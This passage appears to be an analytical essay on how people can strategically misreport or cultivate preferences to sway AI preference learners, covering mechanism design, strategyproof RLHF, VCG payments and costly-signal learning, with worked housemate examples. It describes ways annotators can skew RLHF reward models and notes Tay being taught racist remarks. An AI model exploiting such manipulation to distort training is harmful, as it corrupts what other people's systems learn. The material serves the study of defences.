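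### One person and one learner

Suppose Ben moves out and Ana has all twelve hours to herself. If she exaggerates how much time her report needs, the assistant takes the extra time from her parish records and she has a worse week. If she cultivates another hobby, its hours come out of her own projects, and if she locks her account, she threatens nobody else.

People still act to influence what an AI learns, mostly in useful ways. In Preposterous Universe's podcast interview *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, Russell describes small simulated worlds in which a human and a robot play an assistance game. The human sometimes leads the robot towards a pit to show it where not to go. A robot that took this for an ordinary walk would conclude that the human likes pits, so it does better to treat the walk as a lesson, which benefits them both.

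Some conflict remains, because one person can want incompatible things. Russell says in 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach* that people don't want to become helpless in the long run, so a well-designed machine would sometimes refuse to tie their shoelaces. A person who still wants them tied has a reason to pretend to struggle with them. She would be deceiving the assistant to satisfy her lazier preferences at the expense of others that are just as much her own.

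Ana's later self can also lose out. If the assistant always serves her current wants, Ana could talk herself into caring about fame at thirty and have the assistant spend years building a career that she must live with at forty-five. This takes nothing from Ben, but it uses up time that the older Ana might have wanted for something else.

Few learners serve one person in isolation, either. SuperSummary's guide to Russell's book *Human Compatible* notes that a machine serving only its owner may harm others. If Ana's private assistant books the last place in the archive's reading room, somebody else goes without, and her wants again compete with other people's.

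### Several people and one learner

Russell's reply to Gardels suggests why the move from one person to many matters so much. A machine that adds up everyone's utilities can follow each group's values when its action affects only that group, but it has to make trade-offs when an action affects more than one. Ana and Ben share twelve hours, so every way of dividing them affects both people and requires a trade-off.

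Suppose Ana and Ben each need twelve hours a week to be fully satisfied, and the assistant tries to satisfy both to the same degree. Each gets six hours, or half of what they need. Then Ana's interest in family history grows until she really does need more. If she needs n hours and Ben still needs twelve, she gets 12 × n / (n + 12) hours.

| Ana comes to need | Ana gets | Ben gets | Fraction of current need each gets | Ana's hours as a fraction of her original need |
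|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 6 | 6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 24 hours | 8 | 4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 36 hours | 9 | 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 60 hours | 10 | 2 | 1/6 | 5/6 |

The assistant has made no error here. Its information about Ana's needs is exact and it treats her and Ben alike, so it keeps moving time to whichever of them is harder to satisfy. If Ben comes to need 36 hours too, they are back to six each, which is now only a sixth of what each needs.

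The same rule works against people who learn to expect little. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, recalls the economist Amartya Sen's point that people in constrained circumstances may adapt their preferences to them. Suppose Ana needs 24 hours, and Ben, after months of getting four, resigns himself to needing only eight. The assistant now gives Ana nine hours and cuts Ben to three. Each has three-eighths of what they need, up from a third, so the assistant would record an improvement for both.

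An assistant that maximised total satisfaction would reward a different change. It gives time to whoever gets most from the next hour, so Ana should learn to feel each hour more keenly, as when she got 9.6 hours by caring twice as much. Harsanyi proved that if individuals and the group all follow the standard axioms of rational choice under risk, and the group's ranking agrees with its members' whenever they agree with one another, then the group must maximise a weighted sum:

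W = a × (Ana's utility) + b × (Ben's utility)

The theorem doesn't determine what the weights *a* and *b* should be, or whether *a* should stay the same after Ana's utility function changes. Keeping *a* fixed isn't neutral, because it requires a common scale for Ana's utility before and after the change.

Asking Ana how she feels won't supply the scale, because, as Bernheim points out, people must decide for themselves what the numbers on a happiness survey mean, and they may change their minds when their idea of a normal week changes. If Ana used to rate a six-hour week 5 out of 7 and now rates it 3, she may be suffering more or she may have raised her standards.

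### Is the want its own punishment?

Defenders can reply that Ana is worse off for what she did. She now has what philosophers call an expensive taste, and in the table she goes from having half of what she needs to having a third or less. Anyone who cares about their own future contentment has a good reason not to do the same.

This reply is strongest when much of the want will go unmet, or when the person may lose the assistant but still have the craving. It is weaker if Ana, like the self-modifiers in the 2010 forum discussion, cares little when she chooses about how her later self will feel.

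It also depends on the learner serving her badly. When Ana's square-root utility doubles and the assistant maximises the sum, her hours rise from 6 to 9.6. The extra hours raise her utility from about 2.45 to 3.10 on her old scale, and from 4.90 to 6.20 on her new one. She gains on either scale, unless the craving is a burden even when it is satisfied. Russell compares a machine that knew its owner's preferences very well to Jeeves, the butler in P. G. Wodehouse's stories, who supplies what his employer wants before being asked. Under such an assistant, Ana might hardly notice that her want took more hours to satisfy, though Ben would notice because those hours would come from him.

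The other reply is that policing motives would be worse. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 keen family historians took up the hobby for leverage, and an assistant correctly suspects 80% of them but wrongly suspects 10% of the rest. It will suspect 40 people correctly and 95 wrongly. It will also have to pry into everyone's reasons, which gives people a motive to hide them. This is a good argument against policing motives when the stakes are a few hours of drafting and most people's motives are mixed.

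It is a much weaker argument for letting stronger wants claim more. An assistant can protect Ben without knowing anything about Ana's past. Russell himself accepts an upper bound on the weight of a deeply held belief, since by and large one person's right to live outweighs another's religious reason for killing them. A similar bound on needs would ignore their origins too. If the assistant capped each need at 24 hours, Ana could get at most eight hours while Ben's need stayed at twelve, though she would still gain by reaching the cap. Giving everyone six hours regardless of what they wanted would leave her nothing to gain, but it would give only six to a housemate who was ill and needed ten.

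## The view that the rules should make lying pointless

An assistant that counts everyone's preferences as they stand still has to find out what they are, and under most of the rules described so far, people do better by lying about them. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises rules for people who pursue their own interests, tries to remove that advantage.

Suppose Ana and four housemates must decide how many of the assistant's twelve hours go to household chores. The others ask for 2, 4, 5 and 7 hours, and Ana wants 6. If the assistant averages the requests, asking honestly gets her 4.8 hours. She can get exactly 6 by asking for 12, because the five requests then add up to 30.

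If the assistant instead takes the median, the middle request when all five are put in order, the result is 5 whether Ana asks for 6 or 12. A request below 5 would only pull the result further from 6. Neither Ana nor anyone else can gain by lying, as long as each person has a favourite number and likes other numbers less the further they are from it in either direction.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses a principle that Barberà and Peleg published in 1990 to explain what all strategyproof rules have in common. Other people's reports determine a menu of results for each person, and the rule always delivers that person's favourite from the menu. Under the median, the other four requests leave Ana a menu from 4 to 5 hours. When she honestly asks for 6, she gets 5, the best she could have had. Averaging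 gives her a wider menu, from 3.6 to 6, but she has to lie to get her favourite from it.

### When everyone exaggerates

The other housemates can exaggerate too. In *The Battling Influencers Game*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues study a contest in which several parties each try to pull an average towards their own target. The parties might be companies that supply training data to the same AI. If all the targets differ, in every equilibrium where nobody randomises, all parties except at most one go as far as the rules allow. If one party does stop short of the limit, the average equals that party's target.

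If requests can run from 0 to 12, the housemates who want 2 and 4 hours both ask for 0, and those who want 6 and 7 both ask for 12. The one who wants 5 asks for 1. The average is 5, and nobody can improve on it by changing their own request. This matches the median only because the limit is 12. If the assistant accepted requests up to 20, the person who wants 7 would ask for 20, Ana would ask for 10 and the rest would ask for 0. The average would then be 6.

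The housemates could reach an equilibrium without knowing one another's wishes. Wu and colleagues point out that people can do this by taking turns adjusting their own requests to the latest ones from the others. An assistant watching them would record five strange requests and learn very little about which chores each housemate actually wants.

### The limit on honest voting

The median works because hours lie on a line. Many choices have no such order. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a theorem that limits the rules available for these choices. It applies to any voting rule that picks one winner from the voters' rankings, leaves nothing to chance, lets people rank the options in any order, and allows at least three options to win. If nobody can ever gain by misreporting under such a rule, it is a dictatorship, meaning that one fixed voter always gets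 their favourite.

Relaxing any of these conditions can allow a rule that makes lying pointless. With only two options, majority voting is safe, because a vote against one's favourite can only help the other option. The median is safe because the theorem requires a rule to work for every possible ranking, and some rankings can't occur when people have a favourite number of hours. Drawing a housemate's name from a hat and following that person's wishes is also safe, because a person's report matters only if their name is drawn, and then it decides the outcome.

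The theorem implies that under any other rule of this kind, there is some situation in which a voter would gain by lying. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) notes that this remains true when a neural network has learned the voting rule from data. The theorem doesn't imply that lying is easy or common, however, and designers can measure how often attempts at manipulation succeed and train the network so that fewer do.

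RLHF is vulnerable to strategic manipulation because it is linked to the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation behind that link to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, whose work Bradley and Terry later duplicated without knowing it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell restated the result for RLHF in 2023. According to An and Du, those three also showed that annotators can have a reason to misreport when they differ in ways the system doesn't record.

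Suppose five annotators compare three responses. Three of them prefer A to B and B to C, while the other two prefer B to A and A to C. Against a randomly drawn rival, A is preferred 80% of the time and B is preferred 70% of the time, so A comes first. Now suppose the two who favour B still truthfully rank it first but mark C as better than A, which none of the five believes. A's rate drops to 60% while B's stays at 70%, so training favours B.

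Many developers reduce each comparison to its majority verdict before fitting the reward model. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many rivals they beat. The trick would then fail, because A still beats both rivals by three votes to two. But the Copeland rule has no dictator and lets any of the three responses win, so a different lie must work in some other case.

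### What honesty costs in RLHF

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask how much a system must give up to make honesty the annotators' best strategy. In their model, each of k annotators compares n pairs of responses that the developers have chosen in advance. Every response has measurable features, such as detail or friendliness, and an annotator's satisfaction is a weighted sum of those features, with weights that only the annotator knows. An annotator who lies picks false weights and answers every comparison as though they were true, with the usual Bradley-Terry randomness. Annotators care about how the finished system behaves, and the developers want to maximise average satisfaction.

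Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two existing methods fail to make lying pointless. One of them, Pessimistic Social Welfare, adds up cautious estimates of each annotator's satisfaction. Suppose one annotator cares only about detail and another only about friendliness. Response A has half a unit of each. Response B has three-quarters of a unit of detail and no friendliness. Honest answers give A a total of 1 and B a total of 0.75, so the system picks A and the first annotator gets 0.5. If that annotator pretends to dislike friendliness as much as they like detail, A's total falls to 0.5 and the system picks B. The first annotator then gets 0.75 and the second gets nothing.

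The other method, MaxMin-RLHF, maximizes the utility of whoever is worst off. The same pretence works on it when the second annotator cares about both features equally. The first annotator pretends to get nothing from A and so seems to be the worst off, which leads the method to favor them.

A single liar can do far more damage than this. In an example that fits the paper's general construction, eleven annotators judge two responses, and the largest weight the system allows is 10. The first response scores 0.990 for accuracy, which ten of the annotators value at 1 per unit. The second scores 0 for accuracy, 0.1 for mentioning a café that the eleventh annotator likes, and 0.995 for its use of bullet points, which nobody cares about. If everyone answers honestly, the first response gets a total of 9.90 and the second gets 0.1.

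The eleventh annotator can't win by exaggerating a fondness for the café, because even the maximum weight would raise the second response only to 1. But claiming the maximum weight of 10 for bullet points raises the second response to 9.95, and it wins. The liar gains 0.1, and the other ten lose a total of 9.90. More data wouldn't help, because the system has estimated the false weights perfectly.

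Requiring strategyproofness can reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof RLHF method with k annotators loses at least (k − 1)/k of the achievable welfare (90% with ten annotators), however many comparisons it collects.

The proof turns an election into an RLHF problem in which each candidate is a response with its own feature. Each annotator gets 1 unit of satisfaction from their favourite, very slightly less from their second choice, and almost nothing from the rest. If an RLHF method is strategyproof on such problems, a voting rule that copies its choices must be strategyproof too. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, the method must then either follow one fixed annotator's preferences or choose between the same two responses every time.

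Suppose the method always picks the favourite response of one annotator out of ten. That annotator likes A best and B almost as much, while the other nine like B best and A least. The method picks A, which gives an average satisfaction of 0.1, although B would have given close to 1. If the method can choose only between two responses, satisfaction is close to zero whenever everyone's top two choices are other responses. Picking an annotator at random can do just as badly. If all ten have different favourites but share a second choice, following a random annotator gives an average of 0.1, although the shared second choice would have given nearly 1.

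These cases are extreme because a compromise that suits everybody is available and the method can't choose it. In a group that mostly agrees, following any one member would leave the others only slightly worse off.

### The pessimistic median

To escape the bound, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem to cases where the system can raise or lower the average level of each feature without affecting the others. Their algorithm estimates each annotator's weights separately, with a margin of error for each estimate, and takes the median of the annotators' weights for each feature. It then rates each possible way of behaving by the lowest value that the margins of error allow, and chooses the behaviour with the highest rating. They call the median "pessimistic" because of this caution about uncertain estimates.

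If the algorithm had the exact weights people report, it would be fully strategyproof. Because the features are independent, it pushes a feature as high as it can when the median weight is positive and as low as it can when the median is negative. An annotator who likes friendliness gains nothing by claiming to like it ten times as much, because that doesn't change the sign of the median. Claiming to dislike it could only make the result worse for them.

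With a limited number of comparisons, an estimation error can flip a sign, so lying may occasionally benefit an annotator. The possible gain is at most proportional to √(d/n), ignoring a logarithmic term, where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons. Quadrupling the comparisons therefore halves the limit. The limit also depends on how well an annotator's assigned comparisons cover everything the system might do. They need to cover more than its best behaviour because a lie could steer the system towards any behaviour.

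When annotators are honest, the welfare lost is at most the sum of two terms, one proportional to √(d/k) and the other to k√(d/n). Adding annotators shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. With ten times as many annotators, each must answer a hundred times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same. The same limit holds if annotators exaggerate the size of their weights but keep the true direction, since that only makes the direction easier to infer.

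Real features are rarely as independent as the algorithm requires. A more detailed answer is usually longer, so an annotator who wants detail may have a reason to lie about length.

The welfare guarantee also requires the median weight to settle near the average weight as annotators join, which happens in a symmetrical population but not in a lopsided one. Suppose six annotators slightly dislike a feature, at −0.1 each, and four love it, at 1 each. The feature would add 3.4 units of satisfaction in total, but the system removes it because the median is −0.1. Ignoring how strongly people claim to feel keeps exaggeration from changing the result, but it also prevents the rule from helping a minority who really do feel strongly.

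### What remains unsolved

Wojtowicz and colleagues set aside the difficulty of estimating preferences and ask which rules are strategyproof, meaning that nobody gains by lying. One answer is to break the model's behaviour into separate choices between two actions and let people vote on each. The system counts only the direction of each vote, so nobody gains by exaggerating how much they care. Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't rule this out, because each vote has two options and the votes don't constrain one another. Another is the random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of one person chosen at random. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can reproduce its average effect without choosing a new person for every question. They add that nobody has yet explicitly described all the strategyproof rules that involve lotteries, even for a simple choice from a short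 list.

Designers can also train a neural network to run an auction and penalise it for the most any bidder could gain by lying. An and Du report that such networks have rediscovered the best known auction for a single item. But the training relies on a search for the most profitable lie, and a weak search can make lying look unprofitable when a cleverer bidder could still gain from it. Researchers can now prove that some trained auctions are strategyproof, but only in restricted settings.

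An and Du list resistance to strategic annotators, and to groups that coordinate their lies, among the field's open problems. They also cite Dai and Fleisig's warning that theorems about elections don't transfer neatly to RLHF, where the model keeps changing and producing new candidates as the votes come in. Deployed methods lag behind even the partial solutions. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) notes that existing systems for weighting annotators' feedback largely assume annotators are honest.

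### Charging people for the harm they cause

Voting rules lose information about how strongly people feel. Payments can recover it by making strong claims expensive. The best-known scheme is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, or VCG, after the three economists who developed it. The assistant chooses whatever gives the highest total reported value, and then charges each person for the value that their presence costs everyone else:

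Ana's charge = (the most the others could have had without her) − (what the others actually get)

Suppose Ana and Ben again divide twelve hours, and x hours are worth √x credits to each of them. If both report honestly, they get six hours each. Without Ana, Ben would have had all twelve hours, worth 3.46 credits to him. His six hours are worth 2.45, so Ana pays the difference of 1.01, and Ben likewise pays 1.01. If Ana doubles her scale, she gets 9.6 hours, as before, but Ben's remaining 2.4 hours are worth only 1.55 to him, so her charge rises to 1.91. The extra time is worth 0.65 credits to her, but she pays 0.90 more for it.

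*Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) explains why this works in general. Each person receives the total value to the whole group, plus or minus an amount she can't influence. If she reports honestly, the assistant maximises that total, so honesty is also best for her.

The scheme needs someone who can pay or collect the money. In the basic version, each of n people receives the entire gain from cooperation, but the group creates that gain only once, so whoever runs the scheme has to find (n − 1) times the gain. Taxes can cover some of this, but people may refuse to take part if the taxes are too high. Ausubel and colleagues use this problem to derive a result of Myerson and Satterthwaite. When a buyer and a seller can't be sure that a trade would benefit them both, no voluntary scheme that pays for itself can keep them honest and also secure every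 worthwhile trade. If each person's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best such scheme lets them trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by more than 0.25, and it captures 84% of the possible gains.

A preference learner also has to calculate the charges from much cruder evidence than a list of prices. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) considers households that an electricity company pays to run their heating or laundry at another time. People find it hard to put a price on a late wash, but they can say which of two schedules they prefer. The algorithm asks each household K such questions, fits a Bradley-Terry model to the answers, and calculates the payments from the estimated costs. The most a household can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K. This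 guarantee assumes that costs are a weighted sum of known features and that honest answers follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

Other payment schemes reward annotators for the information in their answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions Bayesian truth serum, one of several older methods that use payments to draw out honest opinions when nobody can check the answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues designed their algorithm to work without payments, which they consider impractical in many real applications. In Ana's household, charges would also favour whoever had the most credits to spare.

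### When the want itself is chosen

Suppose the house has one old parish map to allocate. Ana values it at 5 credits and Ben values it at 8. Under VCG, Ben gets the map and pays 5, the value Ana loses by not getting it, which leaves him 3 credits better off. If Ana lies and claims a value of 10, she gets the map and pays 8 for something worth 5 to her.

Now suppose she cultivates her interest in parish history until the map really is worth 10 to her. She reports this honestly, gets the map and pays 8. She has lost 3 credits by her old values but gained 2 by her new ones. Ben misses out on the 3 credits he would have gained. He shouldn't receive her payment as compensation, because that would give him a reason to claim that the map was worth 9.99 to him.

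Ana's menu was the map for 8 credits or no map and no charge. Her new passion changed which option she preferred, but not the options themselves. Under any strategyproof rule, a person's new want leaves her options unchanged in the same way. Reporting a new want sincerely has the same effect as falsely reporting it earlier would have had, and the rule already ensured that no false report would benefit her. So cultivating a want can't bring her a result that is better by her old standards. Under the Nash solution and the sum rule, by contrast, cultivation got Ana more hours and left her better off even on her old scale.

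A person who cares only about her present aims would therefore have no reason to develop a want in order to influence the rule. But Ana may look forward to being the person who loves the map, and that person is 2 credits ahead. She could also change her wants to fit the outcome. When the median gives the household five hours of chores, she can get exactly what she wants by learning to want five.

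Economists have asked a similar question about investments that people make before they enter a mechanism, including William Rogerson in 1992 and later John Hatfield, Fuhito Kojima and Scott Kominers. Suppose Ana, before she takes up any new interest, could pay 3 credits for a course in reading old handwriting. The map would then be worth 12 to her for research she already wants to do. The most value anyone in the house can get from the map rises from 8 to 12, so after the 3 credits for the course, the house as a whole gains 1. Ana also gains 1, because she gets a map worth 12 and pays 8 for it and 3 for the course. If the course cost 5 credits, Ana and the house as a whole would each lose 1.

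The two figures match because, under VCG, each person's payoff equals the group's total value minus an amount they can't influence. If everyone else's values stay fixed, an investment therefore leaves Ana better off exactly when it leaves the group better off. If the assistant instead gave the map for free to whoever valued it most, Ana might spend 8 credits to raise her value from 5 to 9. She would be better off because she would get a map worth 9 to her, but the value of the map's best use would rise by only 1.

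By the same calculation, Ana's cultivated passion would be worthwhile if acquiring it took less than 2 credits' worth of effort. But the handwriting course helped her do something she already wanted to do, so the same preferences can be used to measure its cost and its benefit, whereas cultivating a passion changes those preferences. By Ana's new valuation, the map has gone to the person who values it most, at 10 against 8, but by her old one it has gone from someone who values it at 8 to someone who values it at 5. VCG provides no way to decide which of her valuations the assistant should use.

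*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) considers AI bidders, specifically language models whose preferences vary with the prompt they receive. Whatever the payments, such a bidder does better by misreporting under some arrangement of prompts, because VCG's guarantee depends on a single true valuation and these bidders don't have one. People's wants are usually steadier than that, but Ana's differ before and after her hobby.

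Honest reporting also doesn't undo the lock on her account, which ruled out any smaller share before anyone reported. Strategyproofness only makes it safe for people to report what they want now.

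## The view that learners should rely on choices that cost something

A rule that can't stop people from gaining by lying might still make them sacrifice something to do it. Anyone can misreport a preference on a form in a second, but people who have to act on a false preference give up things they would rather have had. An assistant that learned mainly from such choices would be harder to mislead.

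Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) develop this idea for AI alignment in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. These games extend the assistance game to one robot that serves several people, its principals, whose preferences may conflict. In the version they study most closely, each person first performs a task while the robot watches. The robot then performs the task itself and tries to maximize the group's total satisfaction.

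### Eating one's own cooking

Suppose Ana and Ben each cook themselves a curry while a kitchen robot watches, and the robot will later cook one for both of them. Ana likes six chillies and Ben likes two. A common family of learning methods matches the average of the demonstrations, so if both cook to their own taste, the robot will use four. As with the averaged requests for chores, Ana can get her way by exaggerating. If she puts ten chillies in her own curry, the average rises to six.

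Real tasks involve long sequences of moves, but Fickinger and colleagues show that a computer can still quickly find the false demonstration that benefits the demonstrator most. The difficulty of the calculation therefore doesn't protect the learner from manipulation.

Ana does, however, have to eat the ten-chilli curry. A number called β measures how much the demonstration itself matters to her compared with what the robot does afterwards. She chooses the curry that maximises

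β × (her satisfaction with her own curry) + (her satisfaction with the robot's curry)

If she rates every outcome with a whole number from 0 to M, and β is larger than M, honesty is her best choice under every rule the robot might use. Any false demonstration loses her at least one unit of satisfaction, weighted by β, and the robot's response can add at most M. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns votes that affect the voter only through the result.

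If the ratings needn't be whole numbers, β has to exceed M divided by the smallest gap between her favourite and anything she likes less. With chopped chillies, that gap can be arbitrarily small, so no β is large enough. Suppose Ana's dissatisfaction is the square of the distance from six chillies. Her best choice is to use 6.8 when β is 1 and about 6.1 when β is 10. She still gains from exaggerating slightly because she can hardly taste the difference, but this does little harm. When β is 10, the robot uses about 4.05 chillies instead of 4.

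The same effect occurs in voting. Suppose three people each vote for one of three dishes, and the robot cooks the most popular, breaking ties at random. Ana values the dishes at 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15. If the other two split their votes between her second and third choices, voting for her favourite produces a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to her on average, while voting for her second choice makes that dish win, which is worth 0.40.

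Suppose she must also eat the dish she votes for, and that this meal matters as much to her as the robot's, so β is 1. Switching her vote loses her 0.05 on her own meal but gains her about 0.07 on the robot's, so she still does it. If she had valued the dishes at 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, she would have lost 0.10 by switching and would have voted honestly. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that one third of all possible preferences in this setting give a person reason to vote tactically when β is 0, but only one ninth when β is 1. The same geometry gives a share of 1/(3 + 6β) for any β, or one in 63 when β is 10. The people who still vote tactically like their top two dishes almost equally.

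In practice β may need to be very large. In the paper's small simulated world, the strategic demonstrator became honest only when β exceeded about 100. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) link the weight of the demonstrations to their number in an earlier paper with the same main title. Suppose each lie lowers the demonstrator's payoff by at least 0.1 and the robot's later action is worth at most 1. If there are more than 100 demonstrations, anyone who lies in over a tenth of them loses more than they could gain. But the robot in this calculation acts only once. β would be very low for an assistant that watched Ana for a week and then served her for ten years.

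Honest demonstrations can also fail to reveal the option that is best for everyone combined. If Ana values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0 and Ben values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the middle option gives the highest total, but neither of them would demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues suggest rewarding people only the first time they choose each option. Since people prefer good things sooner, they then work through the options from best to worst, and the robot learns their whole ranking.

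### Posing as a reluctant cyclist

Araldo, Mayer and colleagues (2026) examine a repeated version of the problem in *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies*. A city pays people to cycle and offers more to those who need more persuading, which gives keen cyclists a reason to pose as reluctant ones. The city has to learn people's profiles from their behaviour, whereas much earlier work assumed that the authority would believe a false profile immediately.

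In each period, the city works out which profile best explains the person's past choices and offers the subsidy it has announced for that profile. The person then decides, with some randomness, whether to cycle, and receives the subsidy only if they do. An imitator has to cycle as often as someone with the fake profile would, so a keen cyclist posing as a reluctant one has to leave the bike at home most days.

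By choosing as someone else would, the cyclist loses some satisfaction at a given subsidy but makes larger offers more likely. Imitation benefits them only if, judged by their true preferences, they gain more from the greater chance of larger offers than they lose.

The gain has a limit because the city can't make different offers to people it can't tell apart. Let R be the difference in average satisfaction, for the imitator, between the highest and lowest subsidies. Let D measure how much one choice can reveal about which of the two profiles a person is following. (D is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is zero for profiles that behave identically, and about 0.01 if one cycles on 60% of trips and the other on 53%.) The evidence grows at most in proportion to the number of past choices, and Araldo and colleagues prove that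 in period t

gain ≤ R × √((t − 1) × D / 2)

If C is the lowest cost of imitation at any subsidy, imitation cannot pay in period t as long as

t < 1 + (2 / D) × (C / R)²

For example, if C is 0.2, R is 1 and D is 0.01, the right-hand side is 1 + 200 × 0.04 = 9, so the cyclist has no reason to imitate before period 9. In period 8, they could gain at most about 0.19, which is less than the cost of 0.2. If C were 0.4, the guarantee would last until period 33. Imitation may remain unprofitable once the guarantee ends.

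Araldo and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about people's profiles can benefit the city by deterring manipulation. This holds for D, but profiles that are hard to tell apart usually behave alike, so an imitator has to change little. If the gap between two profiles' cycling rates halves, C halves and D falls to roughly a quarter, so the date hardly moves. Uncertainty is more useful when it doesn't come from similar behavior. For instance, if the city recorded only a random sample of trips, it would learn more slowly, but an imitator would still have to fake all of them.

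### Eighteen trips in London

Araldo and colleagues test the theory on simulated travellers, with three profiles fitted to records of real trips in London from 2012 to 2015: keen cyclists, public transport users and drivers. The city's best subsidy for a bike trip is nothing for keen cyclists, 15 pence for public transport users and 91 pence for drivers. The table shows what a keen cyclist gains or loses over 18 periods by imitating one of the other groups, averaged over 100 runs.

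| | Imitating a public transport user | Imitating a driver |
|---|---|---|
| **City believes the false profile at once** | gains £1.47 | gains £10.04 |
| **City learns from behaviour** | loses £2.99 | loses £2.87 |

When the city learns from behaviour, a cyclist who imitates a driver gains only 49 pence and loses £3.36. The gain is small because the imitator cycles on fewer than 5% of trips and so rarely collects the larger subsidy. An honest cyclist rides about half the time and, even without a subsidy, values each ride at 36 pence more than the alternatives. With these figures, the formula guarantees deterrence for about 25 periods. In the long run, imitators also lose an average of 13 to 17 pence per period.

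The trips were real, but nobody in the data received a subsidy or tried to cheat. The simulated imitator also has to follow one false profile throughout. Araldo and colleagues defend this restriction on the grounds that people have a limited ability to plan, but a very simple plan would succeed in their own example. Drivers in the simulation don't cycle on 96% of trips, and keen cyclists don't on 48%, so after one skipped ride the most likely profile is "driver", and the city offers 91 pence for cycling the next trip. A cyclist could skip the first ride, losing 36 pence, collect 91 pence on the second, and then cycle as usual, ending up 55 pence better off than if they had cycled every time. The second ride reveals them as a cyclist, so the trick is hard to repeat.

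The city could prevent this by reacting more slowly. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) studies learners that wait before they act on what people do. Suppose each round is worth at most 1 to a person, and they value each future round at 90% of the one before it. If the learner waits d rounds, it isn't worth giving up more than 0.9^d / 0.1 now to mislead it. A delay of 44 rounds brings this limit below 0.1. However, honest people also have to wait longer for help that suits them.

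Relying on choices that cost something works less well when people are patient. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) considers a seller who learns what a buyer will pay from the prices she accepts. The buyer can refuse reasonable prices early on so that the seller offers lower ones later. If she cares about the future as much as the present, the seller's losses grow in proportion to the number of rounds, whatever learning method the seller uses. A buyer with a short horizon loses more by refusing early prices than she gains from lower ones later.

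### What this means for design

Both models favour learning from what people do in their lives over learning from ratings they can give without giving anything up. The assistant that divides its time between Ana and Ben might, for example, give each of them two hours a week to spend as they like. If Ana says her report urgently needs nine hours but spends her own two on parish records, the assistant has reason to doubt her. But her choice would show only what she puts first, not how much her research matters compared with Ben's.

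Hotel reviews offer some evidence from outside the laboratory. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, compared TripAdvisor, where anyone could post a review, with Expedia, where only people who had booked a room through the site could. They checked whether hotels with more to gain from faking had better reviews on TripAdvisor than on Expedia, and whether those hotels' neighbours had worse ones, rather than trying to identify individual fakes. They estimated that an independent hotel with a small owner had about seven more fake positive reviews on TripAdvisor, where the average hotel had 120 reviews, than a chain hotel with a large owner. A booking costs money and also reveals who the reviewer is, so the comparison doesn't show which deters fakers more.

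Answers that commit people to nothing can be unreliable even when nobody is trying to gain from them. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* reviewed 159 comparisons between what people said they would pay for something and what they actually paid. The stated amounts were on average 3.2 times higher.

However, people do not always give up much by changing their behaviour. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) describes people who watch and like niche videos more often than they really want to, to get more of them recommended. In an example from *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023), a viewer skips comedies they would enjoy because clicking on them would distort later recommendations. Skipping one comedy is a small sacrifice, and in this example it leaves both the viewer and the platform better off, so a learner that blocked all strategic behaviour would lose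 some useful instruction.

Other people's reactions can also discourage manipulation. In 2016, pranksters on Twitter taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to make racist remarks in less than a day. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where people face consequences for such remarks.

Some people also dislike lying. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (2026) shows how an employer can use this by asking workers directly for the information it needs. An assistant that stopped asking questions and only watched what people do would lose that advantage, because Ana may find it easier to send requests at midnight than to say she needs nine hours when she needs five.

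Costs also don't always prevent manipulation. In *Learning From Social Interactions*, Lin, Duan and Huang (2024) model friends who badly want a new product but avoid discussing it online, in case the seller notices and charges them more. They give up an enjoyable conversation, and they can end up worse off because the seller takes the trick into account. The costs may also change over time. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026) point out in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* that a system's past decisions affect how much it costs people to game it later. A safeguard that worked when the assistant was new might therefore fail a year later.

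### When the preference stops being false

These costs fall on people who act against their own wants, so Ana, whose interest in family history is real, does not bear them. Araldo and colleagues define the cost of imitation as the difference between behaving according to one's true profile and behaving according to another. If the two profiles are the same, the cost is zero. A keen cyclist who had come to prefer driving would lose nothing by leaving the bike at home. They would be £2.87 worse off, like the imitator, only if judged by preferences they no longer have.

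Suppose the assistant needs to see Ana spend 50 evenings on parish records before it concludes that she cares about them. Each evening she gives up 3 units of satisfaction compared with what she would rather do, and the extra help she hopes for is worth 100. Pretending would mean giving up 150 units, so she wouldn't do it. But if she gradually comes to enjoy the records, and the loss falls steadily to zero over the first 40 evenings, she gives up only about 60. Whether this is a good bargain depends on which of her tastes we judge it by, because by her original tastes she still gives up 150.

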